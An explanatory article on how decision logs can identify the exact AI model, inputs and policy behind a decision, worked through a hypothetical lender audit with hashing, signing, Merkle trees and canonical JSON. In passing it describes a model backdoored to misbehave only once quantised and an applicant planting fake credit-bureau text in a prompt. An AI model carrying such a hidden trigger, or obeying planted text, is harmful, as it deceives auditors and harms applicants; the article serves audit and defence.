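# Verifying which AI model and policy produced a logged decision

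## What a decision record has to identify

A decision record is an organisation's log entry for one decision involving an AI system. Auditors, courts and the people affected by the decision use the record to find out which system was used, what information it had and which rules applied. Several recent formats identify these with short codes computed from the files, because such a code changes whenever the files change. Most of these formats are drafts or research prototypes, often by a single author.

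A hypothetical consumer lender runs an openly available language model on its own servers. The model reads a loan application and the applicant's bank statements, then returns a risk score between 0 and 100. The lender's policy is to decline any application that scores above 65. On 12 March 2026, the system declines an applicant. In October, she disputes the refusal, and an independent auditor asks the lender for its record of the decision.

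| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-03-12, 10:42:07 UTC | When the lender's server wrote the entry |
| Model fingerprint | sha256: 7be1…c09a | A code computed over the model's files |
| Input fingerprint | sha256: 41d8…6e27 | A code computed over everything the system received for this decision |
| Policy hash | sha256: e05a…93f4 | A code computed over the rules, thresholds, instructions and filters in force |
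| Output | Decline; risk score 71 | The result |
| Signature | ed25519: a6f3…18bd | Evidence that the holder of the lender's logging key signed the entry |

The auditor has to get the bank statements, policy text and model from the lender, because the entry doesn't contain them. She can then check that the files she receives in October match the codes the lender logged in March. She also needs the lender's registry, which is the dated list of approved models and policies with their codes.

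*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes the nearest published design, a signed and timestamped bundle for each research grant application. The bundle links a code for the submitted file, a code for the cleaned-up text that the model reads, a measurement of the model and its scoring rubric, and the resulting evaluation. The two input codes let an auditor distinguish the applicant's document from the version the agency's software made from it.

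### Digests, signatures and canonical form

A hash function takes any sequence of bytes, from one letter to a model file of many gigabytes, and computes a fixed-length code called a digest. The lender's record uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest, usually printed as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes give the same digest on every machine, but even a tiny change to them gives an unrelated digest. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in the usual text encoding, yet their digests begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

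An auditor relies on two properties of such a function. One is second-preimage resistance, which means that, given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest. For a sound 256-bit function, the general attack is trial and error, which takes around 2^256 attempts. This protects the auditor when the lender registered an honest model in January and somebody tries to pass off a different model as that one in October.

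Collision resistance is a stronger property, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same digest, even if they can choose both files. Finding such a pair is easier than matching a given digest, at around 2^128 attempts, because the attacker can compare each new digest with all the earlier ones. Collision resistance matters whenever the party under audit prepares the files. Without it, a lender could build a lenient model and a harsh one with the same digest, then register the lenient one and run the harsh one.

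Both properties mean that something is hard to do, not that it is impossible. There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest, but nobody is known to have found two that do for SHA-256. Researchers have found such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so it is a good idea to write the function's name beside each digest, as the lender does.

A digest does not hide the value of a field that can take only a few values, because an outsider can hash each one and see which matches. Beshane (2026) gives this warning in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* about RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a single-author prototype that logs policy decisions.

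A digest also doesn't show who created it, since anyone can compute one. A digital signature can identify the signer. The lender keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. Its software uses the private key and the record to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. The check fails if someone later changes even one character of the record. The auditor must get the public key from a source other than the log, because a forger could supply a false record along with a key that matches its signature. Beshane's verifier never trusts a key merely because it is stored beside the signature.

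*AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol for evidence about single AI decisions, points out that whoever controls a valid signing key can issue a well-formed, correctly signed false report. The lender's signature therefore identifies who answers for the entry but does not establish that the entry is true.

A computer can write the same application as "income 41000, term 36" or as "term 36, income 41000", and the two versions have different digests though they mean the same thing. Before hashing, the lender and the auditor must therefore agree on a canonical form, a single byte sequence for all equivalent versions of the data. AIREP uses RFC 8785, a published specification for putting data in the common JSON format into canonical form.

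### The parts of the deployed system

"The model" in everyday speech covers a good deal more than one file. The lender's score of 71 depended on all of the following:

- the weights, which are the numbers that training produced;
- any adapters, small sets of extra weights that fit the model to a task;
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes;
- the prompt template, the fixed text into which software inserts each application;
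- the sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters the choice of each word;
- the serving software, which loads the weights and does the arithmetic;
- the policy, with its threshold of 65;
- connected data, such as a credit-bureau file that the system looks up while it decides.

A different tokenizer or a reworded prompt could move an applicant across the threshold even if the weights stayed the same. A name such as "credit-model-v3" does not identify the version of any of these parts. It is a label in a configuration file, and it stays the same until somebody edits it, even if the files it refers to change.

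One name can refer to several models, as it would if a lender replaced a model with a quantised copy and kept the old name. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that they need less memory, which produces a different file with a different hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design for running safety tests inside protected hardware. Its protocol gives the original and quantised models separate hashes and produces signed evidence that the quantised model derives from the original.

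Recent designs hash several of these parts. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the model digest covers the base model together with its adapter, so changing the adapter changes the digest even when the base model stays the same. The loading program in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration against fixed digests and lets the serving software load the model only if they match. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical care, logs a digest of the packaged software that produced each verdict, so an auditor can reconstruct the decision with that exact build instead of a later one.

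Other formats protect the log entry but identify the model only by a label. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a SHA-256 digest over every event, but refers to the model in each event by an identifier. An auditor can detect an edited entry but cannot tell from the identifier whether the operator has replaced the files it refers to.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a more elaborate scheme, the Decision Event Schema, which has the same gap. The schema has fields for hashes of the input features and the active configuration, but only an identifier for the model. None of the ten fields required in every record identifies the model. The model identifier is required only for machine-learning decisions, and only in the two fuller of the schema's three tiers of evidence.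 An earlier clinical format that Solozobov surveys records a model's identifier, version and cryptographic hash together. This is better because an auditor needs a hash she can recompute, while staff still need a name they can use in conversation.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, recommends logging the model version and policy configuration, but its list does not include hashes.

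### Three links between the record and the decision

Suppose the lender hands over a set of model files, and their digest matches the fingerprint in the March record. The auditor has then established the artefact link, meaning that the logged fingerprint belongs to a known, preserved model. She can do the same for the policy. If the lender has deleted the March weights, she has nothing to compare the fingerprint with, and nobody can examine the model it identifies.

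The runtime link is the further claim that this model was loaded and running at 10:42 on 12 March. A matching digest does not prove this, and the claim can be false even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, the lender's logging software might read the digest from a configuration file while the server, after a hurried repair, loads an older set of weights. Every record would then carry the correct digest of a model that did not make the decision.

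In Beshane's prototype, the policy digest is the SHA-256 digest of the policy's source text, and the evaluator runs on those same bytes, so a calling program cannot attach the digest of one policy to the logic of another. Beshane states that this protection assumes nobody has replaced the evaluator itself. The prototype records the model identity that the calling program supplies, but does not authenticate it.

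The remaining element is the decision link, the claim that this output came from that execution on this input. Even if the approved model was running, a fault in the queue may have paired one applicant's input fingerprint with another applicant's score, or an employee may have changed the result before the software signed the entry. Bicakci lists such failures as separate threats: the agency runs the wrong model or rubric, it feeds the model a filtered version of the submission, or an insider alters the scores after the model has produced them. A matching model fingerprint would not reveal the filtered submission or the altered scores.

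*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* divides its evidence similarly. The hardware signs one statement about the model's digest and another that fixes the inputs before the computation starts. A third statement binds the model, the inputs and the system prompt (the standing instructions) to the output. Separating them makes sense because each statement can fail while the others hold.

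A hash comparison alone establishes only the artefact link. Adding a signature does not change this, because a signature, as Beshane puts it, "proves that a trusted key signed a statement", and the statement may be wrong about what ran. Evidence for the runtime link can come from attestation, in which hardware signs a report on the software and data it measured inside a protected environment. Running the logged input again on the preserved model and policy, known as replay, can support the decision link. Even with all three links in place, the refusal might be unfair or mistaken, and Bicakci says explicitly that attestation does not certify a good decision.

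### The legal duty to log

Organisations keep decision records to answer complaints, to investigate faults and, increasingly, to comply with the law. The central provision in the European Union is Article 12 of the AI Act. As published on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, it requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation.

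The Article prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems: the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not mention hashes, fingerprints, signatures or model versions. Solozobov reads the Article as calling for tamper-resistant logs, but its text contains no such requirement.

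The reference to substantial modification is still an argument for fingerprints. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers changes that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. A log that identifies the model only by an unchanging name makes such a change hard to notice. A new fingerprint would at least show that something had changed, though a person would still have to judge whether the change was substantial.

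The duty does not yet apply. Leaseurope, a European leasing-industry body, notes that the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. It did not change the wording of Article 12. Annex III includes the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness, so the duty will apply to the lender from 2 December 2027.

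In March 2026, Article 12 did not oblige the lender to log anything. It might not do so after the new date either, because a high-risk system already in service by then generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Once the duty applies, the Act also sets a minimum retention period, which Solozobov gives as six months under Articles 19 and 26(6). The applicant complained in October, nearly seven months after the refusal, so a lender that kept its logs for only the minimum could already have deleted the record.

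## Computing the model fingerprint

The lender's model is a directory containing 14 GB of weights in three files, a tokenizer, a configuration file, a prompt template, a readme and a small adapter that the lender trained on its past loans. The decision record has one field for the model fingerprint, so the lender needs a rule that turns the directory into a single fingerprint. It can hash everything as a single file, hash a list of the files, or build a tree of digests from the arrays of numbers inside the weight files. The choice affects how long the computation takes and how much the auditor can learn if the fingerprint she computes in October differs from the one in the log.

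### One digest for one file

The lender could pack the directory into one archive and hash it with SHA-256. The algorithm combines each 64-byte block of the archive with the result from the previous block, so a computer cannot split the work among its processors.

In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say that SHA-256 on an ordinary processor takes several minutes for a 100 GB model and tens of minutes for one approaching 1 TB. A lender that loads its model once a week can accept that delay. A service that starts new copies all day may prefer to hash once and reuse the result, but Spoczynski and Melara warn that a stored hash will be out of date if somebody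 modifies the files afterwards.

A mismatch shows the auditor only that at least one byte differs. She cannot tell from it whether someone corrected a spelling in the readme or replaced all the weights.

### A signed manifest of many files

A manifest is a list of file paths with a digest beside each. If someone replaces the tokenizer file, only its line in the manifest changes, so the auditor knows which file to ask about.

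A program can also hash several files, or several pieces of one file, at the same time. Sigstore, an open-source project that makes tools for signing software, timed an early version of its program signing a 14 GB model on a machine with 48 virtual processors. Signing took 12.2 seconds with one method and 2.1 seconds with another that hashed 1 GB pieces in parallel. With two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes. The project ran each test once, so these figures are rough.

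Smaller pieces locate a change more precisely, but they make the manifest longer. When spencerschrock, a contributor to the project, raised the piece size from about 1 MB to 1 GB, the manifest shrank by 99.9% and hashing became 5% to 87% faster. Increasing the size beyond about 50 MB gave little further speedup.

The lender should sign the manifest as a whole. If it signed each file separately, somebody could combine files that were never meant to work together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. For example, somebody could pair January's tokenizer with March's weights, and each would still carry a valid signature.

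To fill the single field in the decision record, the lender puts the manifest into canonical form, with the files sorted by path, and hashes it. The lender should not hash the signature file, because signing the same model twice can produce different signature files.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a common format for such manifests, called OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced it in June 2025. Sigstore's program produces a signature in four steps:

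1. It computes a digest of every file in the model's directory, leaving out files that belong to the version-control system git.
2. It writes the paths and digests into a statement. The layout comes from in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which gives each item a name and a digest and adds a field for the type of claim.
3. It signs the entire statement, then puts the statement and the signature into one envelope.
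4. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates, and saves the result as a small separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.

The signature therefore covers every path and digest in the list. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) classes this as an integrity claim, in which a signer vouches that a particular model has a particular digest. The claim does not cover how the model behaves or where it runs.

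The lender can sign with its own key or certificate, but by default the program uses a method without long-lived keys, described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Sigstore issues a certificate that is tied to the signer's login identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. It then adds the signature to a public log whose entries can't be deleted. The lender can watch this log for models that a rogue employee signs in its name. Each entry is timestamped, so the lender can't sign a substitute model in October and pass it off to the auditor as January's.

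Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) first checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. Red Hat tried this on one of IBM's Granite language models. The signed model passed, but after the tester deleted its configuration file, the check failed with a "signature mismatch", although the weights were unchanged.

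IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check, before running the verification, that nobody has added, removed or modified a file. Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option to ignore files that the manifest doesn't list. An auditor who uses that option should inspect the ignored files herself, since one might be an adapter that the serving software loads.

By 2026 the format's main users were companies that publish models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every NVIDIA model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models when their authors upload them to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Google called version 1.0 of the software stable, but the package page for version 1.1.1 classifies it as alpha.

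A publisher's signature lets the lender check the base model it downloads. It doesn't cover the adapter and prompt template that the lender adds, so the lender has to make and sign its own manifest.

### A Merkle tree over tensors

A weight file stores tensors, which are named arrays of numbers, such as the weights of one layer. A Merkle tree starts with a digest of each tensor. A program hashes these digests in pairs and repeats this with the results until one digest is left. This digest, the root, can serve as a fingerprint of the weights.

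For example, four tensors, A to D, might have the two-digit digests 31, 74, 08 and 56. A toy hash combines each pair by multiplying the left digest by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. A and B give 3 × 31 + 7 × 74 = 611, so the digest above them is 11. C and D give 3 × 8 + 7 × 56 = 416, so theirs is 16. Combining those two digests gives 3 × 11 + 7 × 16 = 145, so the root is 45.

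```
Before                               After tensor C changes

           root 45                              root 30 *
          /       \                            /       \
      AB 11       CD 16                    AB 11       CD 71 *
      /   \       /   \                    /   \       /   \
   A 31  B 74  C 08  D 56               A 31  B 74  C 93* D 56

* recomputed
```

Suppose someone retrains tensor C and its digest becomes 93. The digest above C and D becomes 3 × 93 + 7 × 56 = 671, which is shortened to its last two digits, 71. The new root is 3 × 11 + 7 × 71 = 530, shortened to 30. The program reuses the digests of A, B and D and the one above A and B. A real tree has the same shape but uses SHA-256, because anyone could find different inputs that produce the same digest under the toy rule.

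To find the change, the auditor starts at the root and follows the digests that differ: 45 against 30, then 16 against 71, then 08 against 93. She needs the lower digests from March to do this. The decision record contains only the root, so the lender should keep the rest of the tree in its registry.

Rehashing only what changed saves more work as the number of tensors grows. GPT2-XL has 581 tensors by Gan and Ghodsi's count, so if one changes, a program has to rehash only that tensor and about ten pairs of digests. Gan and Ghodsi suggest keeping separate layer digests for audits of fine-tuning, meaning further training that changes only some layers. The layers that were meant to stay fixed must still have their old digests.

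The first computation has to read every byte, but a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs large models, can hash the pieces in parallel because they don't depend on each other. Gan and Ghodsi's fastest tree design ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The gain was smaller for SHA-256 than for the other hash functions because many ordinary processors have special instructions for it. The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, which is small by present standards.

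In most of Gan and Ghodsi's tests, computing a separate digest for each layer took longer than computing a single digest for the whole model. Separate digests also enlarged the signed file from 558 bytes to about 12 KB for an image model with 38 layers, and to 294 KB for one with 932 layers, though 294 KB is only about 0.1% of that model's size.

The lender and the auditor have to build the tree exactly the same way. One of Gan and Ghodsi's designs joins all the tensors before cutting them into blocks, while another makes a small tree for each layer. The same weights generally produce different roots under the two designs, so the lender should log the name of the method with the root.

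They also have to agree on what to hash for each tensor. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a digest of all the weight tensors joined in "canonical order", or a Merkle tree over layers if the model is too large for that. It is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working document that the Internet's standards body has not endorsed, with an expiry date of 2 October 2026. The draft doesn't define the canonical order or say whether the hash includes a tensor's name and shape. Twelve numbers have the same bytes whether they form two rows of six or three rows of four, so the bytes alone don't show a tensor's shape. Hashing the name, shape and number format together with the numbers is safer.

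### What the fingerprint has to cover

Sharif's weight digest covers only the weights. If the lender logged that digest alone, somebody could change the system in any of these ways without changing the logged code:

- A new tokenizer could split "41,000" into different units, so that the model reads the applicant's income differently.
- An edit to the configuration file could change how the model keeps track of word positions in a long bank statement.
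- A reworded prompt template could ask for the risk of a late payment when the old one asked for the risk of default.
- A different adapter could shift every score while the base weights stayed the same.

A bad configuration file will often stop the model from loading, and staff will notice. An edit that leaves the system running but changes an applicant's score, say from 64 to 71, is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed.

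A hash of only the tensors also misses any program code in the model file, whereas a hash of the whole file covers it. Google warns that some formats for saved models let an attacker hide code that runs when somebody loads the model.

The lender should therefore compute its fingerprint from a manifest that includes the tokenizer, configuration, prompt template and adapter. The template is often in the source code of the loan application system, outside the model's directory, so the lender has to copy the exact text into the directory before hashing. If the template also contains lending rules, the policy hash will cover the same text, which is harmless.

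Some systems choose and combine these parts for each request, for example by using one adapter for mortgages and another for car loans. Spoczynski and Melara wrote in 2025 that existing methods could not verify such a combination while still allowing efficient checks of the individual parts. The lender can solve the simpler half of this problem by making a manifest for each permitted combination and logging the digest of the one it used. This works only if the logging software can determine which adapter the server loaded, which depends on the runtime link.

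### Why equal weights can have different digests

Suppose that by October the lender's archive system has split the weights into five files instead of three. The weights are the same as in March, but the auditor's manifest lists different files with different digests, so her fingerprint doesn't match. Such splits are common because, as Red Hat notes, the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends files of around 20 GB and accepts none above 50 GB.

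A tensor root helps here because it depends on the tensors, not on how they are packed into files. In the table, the root is computed over each tensor's name, shape, number format and values.

| Change since March | Manifest digest | Tensor root |
|---|---|---|
| The archive system splits the weights into five files | Differs | Same |
| A program re-saves the weights and writes its version number into the file | Differs | Same |
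| Somebody corrects the readme | Differs | Same |
| Somebody stores the 16-bit weights as 32-bit numbers, with every value unchanged | Differs | Differs |
| Somebody replaces the tokenizer | Differs | Same |

The last row shows why an auditor should not rely on the tensor root alone. Even if the root matches, she still has to compare the other files one by one. The lender can save her some of this work by logging the manifest digest and keeping the tensor root in the registry. The lender will need another program to compute the root, since version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's program hashes only files and pieces of files.

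Incomplete downloads also cause mismatches. IBM reminds users to fetch the tensor files with Git LFS (Large File Storage). Otherwise, the directory may contain short text files that point to the weights instead of the weights themselves.

Another harmless cause of a failed check is a change to documentation stored with the model. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the project's site, ralphbean considers a file that collects signed statements about a model, such as security scan results. If the model's signature covers that file, adding a new scan result changes the file's digest, and the check fails for the whole model. ralphbean proposes leaving such files out of the signature. A lender can do the same with any file that doesn't affect decisions, provided it records the exclusions before a dispute arises.

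### Quantised copies

Quantisation changes the weights themselves, so even the tensor root changes. For example, a program might round the weights 0.41, −0.23, 0.08 and 0.77 to 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The model's outputs may change as a result, and an applicant near the threshold could get a different decision.

The quantised copy therefore needs its own fingerprint, which the lender should log if the copy made the decision. But the auditor cannot tell from this fingerprint which model the copy came from. If the lender tested the original and ran the copy, the auditor also needs a lineage record to connect the two.

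Sharif's draft includes such a record. It contains the digest and signature of the original weights, the digest of the quantised file, the quantisation method, and the name and digest of the program that performed the quantisation. It also lists each layer with its digests before and after quantisation and two measures of rounding error. The issuer signs the whole record.

The maximum absolute error is the largest change to any single weight. In the example above, the changes are 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03, so the maximum is 0.03. The mean squared error is the average of the squared changes, which is 0.000575 here. Sharif suggests that an unusually large error in one layer may be a sign of tampering, and that software should reject copies whose error is above a set limit. The draft leaves the choice of limits to implementers.

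The sample values in the draft, which only illustrate the layout, cannot both be right. They give a maximum error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003, but the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the maximum error, which is 0.00000144. An auditor can run the same check on a real record without access to the weights.

With both sets of weights, she can recompute the errors herself. If the lender has also kept the quantisation program and its settings, she can repeat the conversion and check whether she gets the same file. Otherwise she has to trust the issuer, unless protected hardware produced the evidence, as in *Attestable Audits*.

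Small rounding errors don't show that the quantised copy is safe. The draft describes an attack in which a model looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised. If the attacker prepared the original so that ordinary rounding triggers the bad behaviour, the lineage record will be accurate and the errors will look normal, so the lender has to test the quantised copy as well as the original.

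### Shortened codes

People often shorten a digest to fit a screen or a spreadsheet column. Each hexadecimal digit carries 4 bits, so a ten-digit code has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion.

A collision occurs when any two distinct items in the collection have the same code. Among *n* distinct items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^40 chance of matching. The probability of at least one accidental collision is therefore about 1 − e^(−*n*(*n* − 1)/(2 × 2^40)). This is about 36% for a million items and less than one in a million for a thousand items.

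| Digits kept | Bits | Chance of a collision among 1,000 items | Among 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 1 in 8,600 | Almost certain |
| 10 | 40 | 1 in 2.2 million | About 36% |
| 16 | 64 | 1 in 37 trillion | 1 in 37 million |
| 64 | 256 | Negligible | Negligible |

A lender with a few hundred model versions could use ten digits as a label for years without an accidental collision. But these probabilities apply only if nobody is trying to produce a collision, which an auditor can't assume.

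A dishonest lender that wants to register a lenient model and run a harsh one could prepare a million versions of each model's directory, changing the readme slightly in each. That gives a trillion pairs of one lenient and one harsh version, with about a 60% chance that at least one pair shares a 40-bit code. The weights are the same in every version, so the program has to rehash only the readme and the short manifest, however large the model is. Matching one particular code already in the log would take around a trillion attempts, which a GPU computing a few billion digests a second could finish in minutes.

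The lender should log all 64 digits and shorten them only for display. The fingerprint 7be1…c09a in the printed record shows only eight digits, or 32 bits, so the auditor should compare the full fingerprint in the log before she accepts a match.

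## Computing the input fingerprint

The model fingerprint stays the same until the lender changes the model, but every decision needs a new input fingerprint. The lender has to decide which data counts as the input and how to encode it as bytes. It also has to stop outsiders from checking guesses about an applicant's details against the log.

### What counts as the input

For a conventional scoring model, the input is the feature vector, the list of numbers that software prepares from the applicant's data. Suppose an applicant leaves "years at current address" blank, and the software fills in 0 when it should fill in the average, 6. A digest of her form would still match the form she sent, so it wouldn't expose the error. If the lender also logs a digest of the feature vector, it can't later show the auditor a vector containing the 6 as the original, because the digest wouldn't match.

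A language model receives a prompt, which the lender's software assembles from several sources. The input fingerprint should cover:

- the full rendered prompt, meaning the template after the software has filled in the applicant's data;
- any earlier messages in the same conversation;
- retrieved documents, such as the credit-bureau file, in the order in which the model read them;
- tool definitions, which describe the functions the model may call, and the results of any calls it made;
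- the sampling settings and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices.

Some operators hash only the user's message, which here would be the loan application. Suppose that on 12 March the credit bureau returned the file of another person with the same name, and that file showed two missed payments. By October the bureau has corrected its mistake. The auditor hashes the application and gets a match, but she can't tell which bureau file the model read. If the fingerprint covers the whole prompt, the corrected file produces a mismatch, and she knows to ask for the file from March. An employee could also add an instruction to treat self-employed applicants strictly, and the hash of the application alone would stay the same. Without the settings and the seed, she couldn't rerun the decision under the same conditions.

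The software should hash the same bytes it sends to the model. If it rebuilds the prompt from the database later, the bureau file or the template may have changed.

As with the model's manifest, the lender can compute a digest for each part, list these digests under fixed names and hash the list. It stores the final digest in the decision record and keeps the list separately. The auditor can then check the bureau file without reading the bank statements.

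### Canonical form and RFC 8785

The two JSON records below describe the same applicant:

```
{"term": 36, "income": 41000.00, "name": "Ren\u00e9e"}

{"income":41000,"name":"Renée","term":36}
```

The two records differ in key order, spacing, the decimals of the income and how "é" is written, so SHA-256 gives them unrelated digests. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, RFC 8785, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out rules that turn both records into the second one. The RFC is informational, not an internet standard.

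| Feature | Rule in RFC 8785 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing | Remove all spaces and line breaks between elements | `"term": 36` becomes `"term":36` |
| Key order | Sort the keys, including those in nested objects, but leave lists in their original order | `income` comes before `term` |
| Numbers | Read each number as a 64-bit floating-point value and print it as JavaScript does | `41000.00` becomes `41000`; `2e-3` becomes `0.002` |
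| Text | Write characters in one fixed way, without changing which characters they are, and encode the result in UTF-8 | `\u00e9` becomes `é` |
| Duplicate keys | Forbid them | A record with two `income` keys is invalid |

The number rule is risky for long account numbers. A 64-bit floating-point value can't represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion, so 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become 9007199254740992. Two different accounts would then have the same canonical form and therefore the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues require such numbers to be written as strings, and expect applications to avoid floating-point values for money too. But "41000" and "41000.00" are different strings, so the lender needs its own rule for amounts, such as always writing two decimal places.

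Dates can cause a similar mismatch. Some programs convert a date string into an internal date and back, which may turn "10:42:07Z" into "10:42:07.000Z". The software that computes the digest should leave such strings exactly as it received them.

Unicode, the common system for encoding text, can represent "é" as one character or as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. The two spellings look identical on screen but have different bytes. RFC 8785 deliberately preserves this difference, which suits an input fingerprint because the tokenizer may split the two spellings differently and so affect the score. If the lender wants a single spelling, it should convert the text before building the prompt, so that the model and the hash function receive the same version.

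Duplicate keys are more dangerous. Given `{"income":41000,"income":14000}`, some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so the model might receive 14000 while the logging software hashes 41000. Once a program has dropped one value, later software can't detect the duplicate. The lender therefore has to check the original text for duplicate keys before any program parses it, as Abak requires in AIREP.

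The lender can avoid most of these problems by keeping the exact bytes it hashed. The rendered prompt is already a single string, so the lender can store and hash it as is. The lender needs a canonical form for structured data that passes through a database and may come back in a different layout.

### Joining several inputs

Suppose the lender's software joins an applicant's monthly income and her debts into one string before hashing them:

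```
Income 4100,   debts 12000   ->   410012000
Income 41001,  debts 2000    ->   410012000
```

The two applicants are in very different positions, but their bytes are the same, so their digests are too. One remedy is a length prefix, which gives the number of characters in each value before the value itself:

```
Income 4100,   debts 12000   ->   4:41005:12000
Income 41001,  debts 2000    ->   5:410014:2000
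```

A program reads "4:", takes the next four characters as the income, then reads "5:" and takes the next five as the debts. A comma between these two values would also work, but it would fail for free text that contains commas. JSON puts quotation marks around text and a backslash before any quotation marks inside it, so values in a JSON record don't need length prefixes. Length prefixes are useful when the lender joins raw files, such as PDFs.

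A rendered prompt has the same weakness. An applicant could type "Credit-bureau file: no missed payments" into the comments box, and the resulting prompt might be identical to one containing a real bureau file. Separate digests for the comments and the bureau file would show the auditor where the text came from.

The lender should also begin the bytes it hashes with a fixed label for what they represent, a practice known as domain separation. Otherwise, an applicant could upload a text file containing a list of part digests, and the file's digest would equal the fingerprint of the complete input that the list describes. Labels such as "lender/v1/part" and "lender/v1/input" prevent this because the two sets of bytes begin differently. The auditor can also use the version number to determine which rules to follow when she recomputes an old fingerprint.

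### Why a plain digest does not hide personal data

Anyone who has the log can hash guesses at the input until a digest matches, even though nobody can reverse SHA-256. Suppose one part of the input contains only a date of birth and a postcode. A century has about 36,500 birth dates, and a country might have 100,000 postcodes, so there are 3.65 billion combinations. A laptop computing a million digests a second would try them all in about an hour, and a graphics processor computing a few billion a second would take a second or two. The combination whose digest matches the log is almost certainly the applicant's.

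An attacker can search for a hashed value more easily if he knows what kind of value it is. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization* gives the example of hashes known to be of Spanish phone numbers from a particular carrier. Publishing the canonical form also helps the attacker, because he then knows exactly how to write each guess.

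A full prompt with months of bank transactions is much harder to guess than a short one. But a former employee who has a copy of everything except a credit score between 0 and 999 could find the score in at most 1,000 attempts. Separate digests for each part make guessing easier, because each part is shorter than the whole.

The lender can prevent guessing by hashing the input with a secret. It can use a keyed digest such as HMAC-SHA-256, which combines the input with a secret key, or it can hash the input with a secret random salt generated for each record, for example 32 random bytes. An attacker would then have to guess the key or salt as well, which isn't feasible.

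The salt has to stay secret. Websites often store a password's salt beside its hash, where it still forces an attacker to search separately for each user. A salt stored this way wouldn't protect the birth date and postcode, because a separate search for one applicant takes only seconds.

| | One secret key for all records | A random salt for each record |
|---|---|---|
| The same input arrives twice | The fingerprints match, so a reader of the log can see the repetition | The fingerprints differ |
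| The secret leaks | Attackers can test guesses against every record | Attackers can test guesses against one record |
| An auditor checks one decision | She needs the key, which would let her test guesses about other applicants | She needs only the salt for that record |
| The lender wants to make one record uncheckable | Destroying the key affects every record | It destroys one salt |
| Storage for a million decisions | 32 bytes | 32 MB |

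Salts are the better choice for the lender because an audit usually concerns particular decisions. If the lender hashes the parts separately, each part needs its own salt. The final fingerprint then doesn't need a salt, because nobody can guess the part digests without the salts.

### Who holds the key or salt

The auditor needs both the input and the key or salt to recompute the fingerprint. If the lender keeps the key and runs the computation for her, she has to trust the lender's program. She can check the signature on the decision record without the input, key or salt, because the signature covers the fingerprint and not the input itself.

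The lender should store the salts outside the log, where fewer employees can read them. It shouldn't hold the only copy, though, because it could claim to have lost the salt of an embarrassing record. An independent custodian could hold a second copy. The lender could also send each applicant the salts for the documents she supplied, along with the decision.

All salts should have the same fixed length. Otherwise, a dishonest lender could log an income of 41000 and later claim that the "4" was the last character of the salt and that the income was 1000. The digest would still match because the hashed bytes would be the same.

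### What European data protection bodies say

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warn in their joint paper *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019) that hashing can leave a high risk of identification. They call for an objective analysis of that risk before an organisation relies on hashing.

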